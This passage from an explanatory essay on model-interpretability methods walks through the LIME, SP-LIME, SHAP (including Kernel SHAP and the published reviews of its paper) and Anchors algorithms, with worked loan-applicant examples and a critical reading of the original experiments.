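Cutting at the quartiles also means that two applicants who fall in the same quarter on every numeric feature, and match on every category, get the same distribution of copies and masks. Their explanations will be the same apart from sampling noise, even if the model approves one and rejects the other. Someone who wants to know why the model treated two similar people differently may learn nothing from these explanations.

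A user can turn off the cutting of numeric features into ranges, and the surrogate's weights then describe slopes instead of the effect of being in a given range. The software still samples around the average of the training data unless the user tells it to sample around the applicant.

The package also fits the model differently from the paper. By default, it adds features one at a time if the explanation has six or fewer, and otherwise takes the features with the largest weights in a fit on all of them. The Lasso is an option. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. With thousands of copies, the shrinkage makes little difference unless a narrow kernel gives most of the copies almost no weight.

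### Choosing which predictions to explain

A reader learns little about a whole model from one explanation, and reading thousands takes too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick" LIME), which selects a small set of predictions whose explanations cover the important features without repeating them.

SP-LIME first explains every prediction in a collection and puts the sizes of the weights in a table W, with a row for each prediction and a column for each feature. It then gives each feature j an overall importance,

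Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

Because of the square root, a feature with four times the total weight counts only twice as much. The coverage of a set of explanations is the sum of Iⱼ over the features that appear in at least one of them. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations she is willing to read, and SP-LIME looks for the set of B explanations with the highest coverage.

For example, suppose that the explanations of four newsgroup messages contain these words, each with a weight of 1:

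| Message | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host |
| 2 | Posting, Host, Re |
| 3 | Posting, Re |
| 4 | God |

"Posting" appears three times and has an importance of √3 = 1.73. "Host" and "Re" each have 1.41, and "God" has 1. With a budget of two messages, SP-LIME first picks message 2, which contains words with a total importance of 4.56. Messages 1 and 3 would add no new words, so it then picks message 4, which adds "God", even though that is the least important word in the table.

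Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. SP-LIME uses a greedy method, adding the explanation that increases coverage most at each step. This works reasonably well because coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. At any step, adding all B explanations from the best set would close the remaining gap to the best coverage, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best coverage, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

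The guarantee applies only to coverage, not to whether a person who reads the chosen explanations understands the model. The procedure can also be slow, because it explains the whole collection before choosing which explanations to show. At ten minutes per image, a thousand images would take about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues left a further problem with images for future work. The twelfth patch of one photograph is unrelated to the twelfth patch of another, whereas the word "Posting" is the same feature in every message.

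### Experiments with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models for which the answer was known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, restricting the models to at most ten words for any one review. They then used each explanation method to pick ten words and counted how many of the words the model had used were among them. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

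"Why Should I Trust You?" compares LIME with the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues and with a greedy method that keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes. The greedy method did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on trees, where removing a single word often has no effect because other words can substitute for it.

The models in this test used at most ten words and the explanations listed ten, so an explanation always had room for every word the model used. The score also leaves out the weights, so an explanation could name the right words but overstate how much some of them mattered. And the models were simple enough to read directly, whereas LIME is meant for models too complex for that.

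The next experiment used models that are harder to interpret, including a random forest on averaged word vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user then used each explanation to judge whether to trust the prediction. If the method gave weights, as LIME and the gradients do, the simulated user subtracted the untrustworthy features and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. If the method gave only a list of features, it rejected the prediction if the list included any untrustworthy feature.

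Across four types of model and two sets of reviews, the F1 scores were 0.92 to 0.97 for LIME, 0.82 to 0.94 for the gradients, 0.45 to 0.58 for the greedy method, and 0.14 to 0.15 for lists of random words. The large gap between LIME and the greedy method is partly due to the rule for lists, under which the simulated user rejects a prediction if any listed word is untrustworthy. When a quarter of all features are untrustworthy, ten random words avoid them all only about 6% of the time, so the user rejects nearly every prediction. The comparison with the gradients is fairer, and LIME's lead there was sometimes small, such as 0.96 to 0.94 on the random forest for book reviews.

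A third simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy was no help in choosing between them. The simulated user read a few explanations from each forest, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. LIME beat the greedy method throughout, and the gradients did only slightly better than chance. Choosing the explanations with SP-LIME instead of at random helped most when the user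 read only a few.

The simulated user always recognises artificial features, but real users may not, so these results are closer to an upper limit on how useful the explanations could be.

### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier, the original, which scored higher on held-out posts, and the cleaned version, which scored higher on new web pages. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with a hundred people in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and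 the messages were chosen either by SP-LIME or at random.

Most workers picked the cleaned classifier in all four versions. LIME did better than the greedy method, and SP-LIME's selection did better than a random one. Most of the workers who explained their choice said that one classifier used words more clearly related to the topic. The greedy method also worked, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. The task also suited explanations, because "Posting" and "Host" are plainly not about religion.

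Another group of workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each worker saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues started with ten workers and retrained the classifier once per worker. They then showed each of the ten classifiers to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

Accuracy on the web pages improved, though the workers did not know those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under eleven. Workers removed about 200 words along each path when SP-LIME selected the explanations and 157 when the selection was random. SP-LIME's selection also led to better classifiers. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the 200 words, and later workers made up for bad choices by earlier ones.

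Another type of model showed similar faults. In their introductory article, Ribeiro and colleagues report that a random forest trained on the same messages reached 92.4% accuracy on the test set and also relied on "posting".

### Huskies and wolves

The best-known experiment in the paper uses a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it a bad one by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

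Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 people with a background in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority whether each participant had mentioned the snow or the background.

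| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped these participants notice the snow. Fewer than half had thought of it before, although the two mistakes were strong clues. But of the 27 participants, 25 mentioned the snow afterwards and 3 still trusted the classifier, so at least one person did both.

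The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Nobody saw a good classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people distinguish good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. It also had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, and some people might have spotted the snow on a second look at the same pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They had put the flaw in the classifier themselves and knew what the participants ought to find, though people often retell the story as the discovery of a hidden flaw.

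### Limits that the paper states

Ribeiro and colleagues tested only linear surrogates, and they suggested comparing these with decision trees and other kinds of explanation in studies with real users. They acknowledged that they had not tried speech, video or medical data. They also wanted faster explanations, since ten minutes per image is too slow for someone working with a model interactively.

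Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had no theory for how many altered copies an explanation needs. They described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant copies little weight, but they reported no test of whether repeated explanations of the same prediction agree. The later survey *Which LIME should I trust?* and *ABLE* (Lei, Kacker and Kuhn, 2026) both list instability among LIME's main problems.

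## SHAP, 2016 to 2017, a prediction divided by Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on a kernel that the user has to choose, and they need not add up to the prediction. In a short workshop paper of November 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee proposed a kernel that deals with both problems. They kept LIME's weighted regression and showed that, with this kernel, the weights equal the Shapley values that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had been estimating by sampling. They called the results "expectation Shapley values" and introduced the name SHAP in a longer paper in 2017.

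Scott Lundberg was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Su-In Lee chaired his dissertation committee. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg (2019) writes that his methods grew out of problems his group met when applying machine learning to biology and medicine. One project was a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall during surgery, and such a warning is hard to act on without the reasons for it.

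The workshop paper also introduced a way of drawing the explanations. Each bar starts at the base value and ends at the model's output, with red segments for features that raise the prediction and blue segments for features that lower it. Lundberg and Lee drew many bars side by side for a model of 2,000 small decision trees that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor. They suggested this was because many people had reported a joint income, but the drawing can't confirm that.

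In a course lecture, Lee (2022) credits SHAP with having "popularized" Shapley values in machine learning and lists earlier work with them from 2001, 2009 and 2016. The link to LIME was new in 2016, as was the claim that other explanation methods ought to produce Shapley values too.

### Six methods with the same form

The 2017 paper defines an additive feature attribution method as one that explains a prediction with a linear function of the mask:

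g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here z′ is a mask over M features, φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Lundberg and Lee place six earlier methods in this class. LIME belongs because its surrogate model is linear. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, then passes the difference in output back through the layers to give each input a share. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation set to zero.

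The other three already used the Shapley value: the Ljubljana group's sampling method, Datta's Quantitative Input Influence, and "Shapley regression values", which Lundberg and Lee attribute to Lipovetsky and Conklin. Lundberg and Lee describe this last method as retraining the model on every subset of features and comparing the predictions for one input. That description fits the Ljubljana group's 2009 method better, because Lipovetsky and Conklin divided R², which measures how well a whole regression fits.

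Methods that share this form can still give different numbers for the same prediction, as LIME and the Shapley value do for the loan applicant. Lundberg and Lee make the stronger claim that only one set of numbers has all three of a list of desirable properties.

### Three properties and one solution

The properties are:

1. Local accuracy: the base value and the attributions of the features present add up to the model's output for the input.
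2. Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
3. Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the others, the feature's attribution does not fall.

Suppose the lender stops accepting guarantors, so that the rule becomes "steady income and savings". Savings now decide the outcome for every applicant with steady income, not only for those without a guarantor. They never add less than before, so consistency means that their attribution cannot fall. Their Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

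Missingness matters little here because the applicant has all three features. It matters when an applicant has no guarantor, because that feature should then receive zero attribution.

According to the paper's first theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties. The theorem rests on Young's 1985 axioms of efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, which only the Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy and monotonicity to consistency. The workshop paper had also listed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee dropped it in 2017, saying it was redundant in this setting.

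Symmetry isn't redundant. Suppose an explanation adds the features in only one order: steady income, then savings, then the guarantor. Savings turn the rejection into an approval, so they get 1 and the other two features get 0. These numbers add up to the output. They also satisfy consistency, because each attribution is what the feature adds to one particular subset, so it can't fall if the model changes and the feature adds at least as much to every subset as before. But savings and the guarantor have identical roles in the model, and only symmetry rules out giving them different attributions.

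Aaron Fisher generalizes the point in an undated comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, noting that any weighted average over the orders satisfies the 2017 properties. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample of the same kind and, like Fisher, traces the error to one line of the supplementary proof. That line swaps two features and assumes that the explanation can't depend on which is which, which is already a form of symmetry. Van Batenburg proves the theorem in full after restoring symmetry and limiting the conditions to features present in the input.

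The repair is easy, but Fisher doubts that symmetry is always desirable. In his invented example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. Learning about a fever raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20 if it is the first fact known, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 after a positive swab. Clinics normally check for fever before taking a swab, so orders that start with the swab arguably deserve less weight. Equal weights would then understate what the fever check contributes in practice. Feldman had proposed weighting the orders unequally in regression, for different reasons. When someone is debugging a model, no feature naturally comes first, so equal weights seem the sensible default.

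The formula printed with the theorem also has a mistake in its factorials, which Lundberg and Lee corrected in an errata document. The version given earlier in the discussion of Shapley's work is correct.

### The theorem needs a value function

Even with symmetry, the theorem only says how to divide a value function that somebody has already chosen. Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional expectation

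v(S) = E[f(x) | x_S],

the model's average output over inputs that share the known values x_S. With no features known, this is the average output over all inputs, which is the base value. Conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so in practice they replaced the hidden features regardless of the known ones. The difference between these two kinds of removal became the subject of a long dispute from 2019.

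Lundberg and Lee were later explicit about this dependence in a survey with Chen and Covert, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). The survey points out that a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game until someone defines one from it. Its example is a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with hidden features replaced by zero. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the model is adjusted to give everybody the same prediction as before.

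The loan applicant's Shapley values also changed when a hidden feature counted as present half the time instead of absent. Each set of values is the unique solution for its own value function, and the axioms don't determine which set to use. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution. A user told that SHAP is the only method with certain properties therefore also needs to know how it removed the features.

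### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with LIME's regression. It drops LIME's penalty on the length of the explanation and gives a mask with s of the M features the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s features. For the empty mask and the full mask the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the surrogate must be exactly right there, which gives two constraints:

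- φ₀ = v(∅), the output with every feature hidden;
- φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x) − φ₀.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a weighted regression guarantees attributions that add up to the output only if both of these masks have infinite weight. LIME gives the original input a finite weight of 1, so its attributions need not add up to the output.

LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are hidden, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a mask that keeps one feature gets the same weight as a mask that keeps all but one. With 15 features, each of these masks has 1,716 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. Kernel SHAP isn't local in LIME's sense, because it gives heavy weight to masks with very few features, which are far from the original input. It explains a single prediction using the model's behaviour across the whole range from the original input to one with every feature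 hidden.

Why does this kernel work? Minimising the weighted error under the two constraints gives, for any two features i and j,

φᵢ − φⱼ = M/(M − 1) · Σ π(s + 1) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

where the sum runs over the subsets S that contain neither feature, and s is the size of S. Putting in the formula for π turns the factor in front of each bracket into

s!(M − s − 2)! / (M − 1)!.

Subtracting Shapley's formula for j from his formula for i gives the same factor. The regression and Shapley's formula therefore give the same difference between the values of any two features. They also give the same total, so they give the same value for every feature.

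Other kernels divide the prediction differently, and according to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) some of these divisions are familiar too. Weighting all masks equally, as in the first LIME calculation for the loan applicant, gives what game theorists call the Banzhaf value, which averages what a feature adds over all subsets of the other features instead of over all orders.

With many features nobody can query every mask, so Kernel SHAP samples them:

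1. Draw masks, either in proportion to the kernel or with the kernel as a weight in the regression.
2. For each mask, fill in the hidden features, usually from background data, and average the model's outputs.
3. Fit the linear surrogate to these averages by weighted least squares.
4. Enforce the two constraints, either by eliminating two of the unknowns or by giving the empty and full masks a very large weight.

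*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions a weight of a million for the last step. It also explains that the regression uses its queries efficiently because each output helps to estimate every feature's attribution. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, a pair of queries gives information about only one feature.

### The loan applicant again

Averaging over the six orders gave the applicant's steady income a Shapley value of 2/3, and her savings and guarantor 1/6 each. The regression should give the same answer. With M = 3, a mask with one feature has weight 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3, and one with two features 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3. All six partial masks have the same weight, so the weights can be ignored. The output is 0 with nothing present and 1 for the applicant, so the base value is 0 and the attributions a, b and c satisfy a + b + c = 1.

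| Mask (A, B, C) | Model's output | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | a + b | c |
| 101 | 1 | a + c | b |
| 011 | 0 | b + c | −(1 − a) |
| 100 | 0 | a | −a |
| 010 | 0 | b | −b |
| 001 | 0 | c | −c |

The squared errors add up to a² + (1 − a)² + 2b² + 2c². Savings and the guarantor are interchangeable, so b = c = (1 − a)/2, and the sum becomes a² + 2(1 − a)². This is smallest when 2a = 4(1 − a), which gives a = 2/3 and b = c = 1/6.

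| | LIME, equal weights | LIME, halving kernel | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Savings | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Guarantor | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Constant or base value | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Surrogate for this applicant (output 1) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Surrogate for steady income alone (output 0) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

All three explanations rank the features in the same order. Only Kernel SHAP's numbers can be read as shares of the approval, because only they add up to this applicant's output when added to the output for an applicant with none of the features.

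Kernel SHAP's exact fit at both ends makes its fit in between worse. The model rejects an applicant who has only a steady income, but Kernel SHAP's surrogate gives her 0.67, which is further from the model's output than either version of LIME. Over all eight masks, its squared errors add up to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for LIME with equal weights. LIME's surrogate is therefore better here for predicting what the model does with other applicants, though neither is good.

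### Linear models and neural networks

For a linear model, Shapley values need no sampling. If the model is f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ and hidden features are replaced independently of the known ones, then

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]).

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk, in percentage points, starts at 2 and adds 4 for each late payment and 1 for each open loan. The average applicant has one late payment and three open loans, and one applicant has three of each. Her risk is 2 + 12 + 3 = 17, and the average is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Her late payments get 4 × (3 − 1) = 8, and her open loans get 0 because she has as many as the average applicant.

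The correct base value is 9, which is b plus the sum of each weight times its feature's average. The paper gives it as b alone, which is 2 here, and the explanation would then add up to only 10.

Linear SHAP doesn't return the model's own coefficients, which puzzled one conference reviewer because a linear model is already interpretable. A coefficient measures how much the prediction changes when a feature increases by one unit, while an attribution measures how far the feature's current value moves the prediction from the average, as in the example of the two investments. A lender advising this applicant whether to take out another loan therefore needs the coefficient of 1 rather than the attribution of 0.

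Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values in neural networks. It computes the values for small components of the network, such as a linear layer or a unit that outputs the maximum of its inputs, and combines them by passing multipliers backwards through the layers. This is much faster than querying the whole network on thousands of masks. The result is approximate because correct values for each component don't necessarily combine into correct values for the whole network.

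TreeSHAP, the fast method for decision trees that many people now mean by SHAP, came later.

### Fewer queries on two decision trees

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with the older sampling method and with LIME on two decision trees. One tree used all ten of its features, and the other used only three of a hundred. They explained one prediction of each tree with increasing numbers of queries, and repeated every estimate 200 times to see how much it varied.

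Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than the sampling method to produce estimates close to the true Shapley values. Part of this advantage came from the Lasso, which Lundberg and Lee used in a corrected ("debiased") form. The Lasso favours explanations that assign zero to most features, so it suits a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features. The experiment counted queries, not running time, and it tested only two trees, a narrow basis for a claim about models in general.

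LIME produced different numbers. In Lundberg and Lee's workshop version of the experiment, the two methods even gave opposite directions for a feature's effect in the tree that used all ten features. In the other tree, only the sizes of the effects differed. These results show that the kernel matters in practice, but not that LIME was wrong, because the standard of comparison was the Shapley value, which LIME does not try to estimate.

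### Turning an eight into a three

In another experiment, Lundberg and Lee used each method to identify the pixels that led a neural network to classify a handwritten digit as an 8 rather than a 3. They then erased the 20% of pixels whose removal, according to the explanation, would do most to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). The better the explanation, the larger this change should be.

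Over 20 random images, the methods closer to Shapley values did better. The original DeepLIFT did worse than both Kernel SHAP and a newer version of DeepLIFT that its developers had revised to approximate Shapley values. An advantage of the test is that it relies on the network's behaviour instead of anyone's opinion. However, it suits methods that work by hiding pixels, since it scores every method on what happens when pixels are removed.

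Lundberg and Lee left LIME out of this test in the version they submitted, saying that its patches of similar pixels were unsuitable for digits. A reviewer objected that LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in their kernel, so Lundberg and Lee could easily have run LIME on single pixels. The published paper includes LIME run this way.

### The conference reviews

SHAP appeared at the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which publishes its reviews. The three reviews of Lundberg and Lee's paper are favourable overall. The most detailed praises the theoretical basis and calls Kernel SHAP a significantly better way to approximate Shapley values than sampling, but also lists several faults.

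The clearest problem was an error in Max SHAP, an algorithm for functions that return the largest of their inputs. The reviewer gave an example in which input a was 10, with a reference value of 9, and input b was 6, with a reference value of 0. The maximum is 9 when both inputs are at their reference values and 10 when both are at their actual values, so the difference to divide is 1. Input b never affects the maximum, because 6 is below both values of a, so a should get 1 and b should get 0. But the algorithm gave b a value of 3. It did not account for the reference values of inputs not yet added, one of which may be the largest number present. Lundberg and Lee had apparently tested it only on inputs that all had the same reference value.

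The reviewer also found the proof for Kernel SHAP terse and incomplete, though another reviewer described the paper as "technically sound with detailed proofs". In the submitted version, Lundberg and Lee had checked the result by computer for up to ten features, and on thousands of random models with more. The first reviewer expected the check to compare the coefficients that the regression and Shapley's formula give to each subset, which would have verified the result for every model with that many features. But the code compared final values for particular models, and it called functions that were missing from the supplement.

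The published version has an algebraic proof, which gives the empty and full masks large finite weights and then lets those weights grow without limit. It also cites a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues, which *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) credits with representing the Shapley value as a constrained regression. The detailed review ends with a note that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues it raised.

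The proof still had a gap. As van Batenburg points out, it assumes that the best fit under ever larger weights approaches the best fit under infinite weights, which isn't true of every minimisation problem. *KernelSHAP-IQ* proves that it is true here. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) avoids the limit by imposing the constraints from the start. It then uses the idea the reviewer had in mind. Because both calculations are linear in the value function, they only need to be compared on value functions that equal 1 for a single subset and 0 for all others. Kernel SHAP's theorem therefore holds. None of the three reviews mentions that the other theorem is missing the symmetry axiom.

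### Dividing credit as people do

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. They described a simple model to participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide its output among the inputs.

Thirty people considered a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if she has both, and 0 if she has neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each gets an average of (5 − 3)/2 = 1. With the halving kernel from the loan example, LIME would give each symptom −1/3, as if each made the patient slightly less sick.

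A separate group of 52 people heard about three men who answered questions and together earned $1 for each question the highest scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. If the highest scorer joins before the second-highest, he adds $5 and the second-highest adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second-highest adds $4 and the highest adds $1. Averaging over the orders gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0.

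The participants' answers matched SHAP much more closely than LIME on the sickness score, and much more closely than DeepLIFT on the profits. But the paper plots only the most common answer in each group, which a majority may not have given. Both problems are also small fair-division puzzles, the kind of problem Shapley designed his value for.

In the detailed review of Lundberg and Lee's paper, the reviewer says that these examples were chosen to favour SHAP, and offers one that might count against it. Some units in a neural network output zero unless the picture matches a pattern well enough. If the picture doesn't match, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive values to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative values to the rest. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 only if two pixels are both dark, and each is dark half the time. For a picture in which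 only the first is dark, the output is 0 and the base value is 1/4. SHAP gives the first pixel +1/8 and the second −3/8. This division is reasonable for explaining why the output is below average, but a person who compares the output with zero would see no difference to explain.

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand it. Readers are less likely to misread an explanation that divides credit as they would, and LIME's −1/3 for a fever could confuse a doctor. But the participants agreed with SHAP about how to share out the score, which was the question they had been asked. SHAP's attributions can mislead a reader who wants to know what would happen if the patient's fever went away. Her score would rise from 2 to 5, but the fever's attribution of +1 suggests that it would fall.

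The participants also knew the whole model before they divided anything, whereas a SHAP user normally gets the division and has to infer something about the model. Suppose a different sickness score adds one point for each symptom. A patient with both symptoms again scores 2, and SHAP again gives 1 to the fever and 1 to the cough. With a base value of 0 in both cases, the two explanations are identical. But a patient with only a fever scores 1 on this model and 5 on the study's model, and a reader who knew only the explanation would probably guess 1.

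## Anchors, 2016 to 2018, rules sufficient for a prediction

A reader cannot tell from LIME's weights or SHAP's shares which other inputs they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin raised this problem with LIME in 2016, the same year they published it. Their short workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule instead. They called the method anchor-LIME, and it became Anchors in their 2018 paper.

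LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but that weight is accurate only for sentences close to that one. A reader who then sees "not good" can't tell whether it is close enough for the weight to apply, because the proximity kernel defines closeness by cosine distance, which people don't calculate in their heads.

Ribeiro and colleagues judge an explanation by how well people who have read it can predict the model's output for new inputs. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the output, precision is how often those predictions are right, and effort is how much work predicting takes. A rule takes little effort to apply because its conditions are easy to check.

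### Precision, coverage and two thresholds

In symbols, if the input x meets the conditions of a rule A, and z is a copy drawn from the perturbation distribution, the rule's precision and coverage are

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A),

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A).

Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so Anchors estimates it from samples and requires

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

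The threshold τ, 0.95 in the 2018 paper, limits the share of exceptions to the rule. δ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.05, limits the risk that an unlucky sample makes a rule below the threshold appear to meet it. Among the rules that meet the threshold, Anchors looks for the one with the most coverage.

The workshop version looked for the shortest rule instead. Shorter rules usually cover more inputs, but not always. A rule with two conditions that each hold for 90% of inputs covers at least 80% of them, more than a rule with a single condition that holds for 10%.

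For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues make a copy by keeping the rule's conditions fixed and taking all other values from one row of real data. The values from that row are therefore consistent with each other, but may not be consistent with the fixed ones.

### Searching for a rule

An applicant with 12 features has 4,095 possible rules, and a review with 30 different words has more than a billion. Anchors therefore builds rules up one condition at a time:

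1. Start with the empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that the input meets, in every possible way. Discard any extension that covers no more than the best anchor found so far, because further conditions can only reduce its coverage.
3. Sample copies that satisfy the remaining candidates, and keep the B candidates with the highest precision.
4. Check whether each of these is an anchor, drawing more copies if its precision is still too uncertain to compare with τ.
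5. Record the anchor with the most coverage so far, and go back to step 2 until no candidates remain.

Keeping B rules at once is called beam search. With a single rule, one bad choice early on would spoil everything after it.

Step 3 uses most of the queries, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines (the "arms") with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one in few pulls. Here each candidate rule is an arm. Each pull draws a copy that satisfies the rule and queries the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

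The algorithm for choosing the pulls, KL-LUCB, comes from a 2013 paper by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each rule's precision. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly picks two rules, the one with the highest estimated precision and the one with the highest upper bound among the rest. It draws one copy for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. Rules that are clearly worse get few queries. The version that keeps B rules works similarly.

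The "KL" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If a share p of n copies kept the prediction, the lower bound is the smallest q that satisfies

n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β,

where β is larger if one wants more confidence. For a single check at 95% confidence, β is ln 20, or about 3. If every copy keeps the prediction, 59 copies are then enough to put the lower bound above 0.95. The workshop version used Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound, which would need about 600. If only 96% of the copies keep the prediction, even the KL bound needs about 2,700. The real search needs more than these figures, since it checks many rules many times, but they show why a rule whose precision is close to τ is expensive to test.

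With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the explanations in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test how sensitive the results are to these settings. They point out that the search always ends, because a rule that matches the input exactly is always a valid anchor. Such a rule can fail to be an anchor once software sorts numbers into ranges, since two applicants in all the same ranges may get different predictions. Alibi, a software package with its own version of Anchors, then returns the best rule it has, even though it misses the threshold, according to its documentation.

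### Two anchors for the loan applicant

Suppose each altered copy of the loan applicant has each of her three features with probability 1/2. The eight masks are then equally likely, and one can read the precision of every rule from the table of outputs:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1 |
| Steady income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
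| Steady income and savings | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steady income and guarantor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Savings and guarantor | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

At τ = 0.95, steady income with savings and steady income with a guarantor tie as the best anchor. At τ = 0.7, the best anchor is steady income alone, which covers twice as many applicants as either.

Both anchors at τ = 0.95 have a precision of exactly 1, so no amount of sampling could separate them. The tolerance ε ends the comparison anyway, and chance or the order of the features decides which one the applicant sees. If she sees the rule with savings, she may conclude that her guarantor made no difference. But the rule only means that steady income and savings are enough, and she could in fact have done without the savings.

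The LIME and SHAP surrogates can also predict what the model does with other applicants, if any value above 0.5 counts as an approval. Kernel SHAP and LIME with the halving kernel are both right about seven of the eight possible applicants and wrong about the one with only a steady income. The anchor is right about both applicants it covers and gives no prediction for the other six. Which is more useful depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be.

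The anchor also depends on how one draws the copies. Suppose 80% of them have savings and, independently, 80% have a guarantor. Only 4% of the copies with a steady income then lack both, so steady income alone has a precision of 0.96 and becomes the anchor at τ = 0.95, although the model, the applicant and the threshold are the same.

### Anchors for real models

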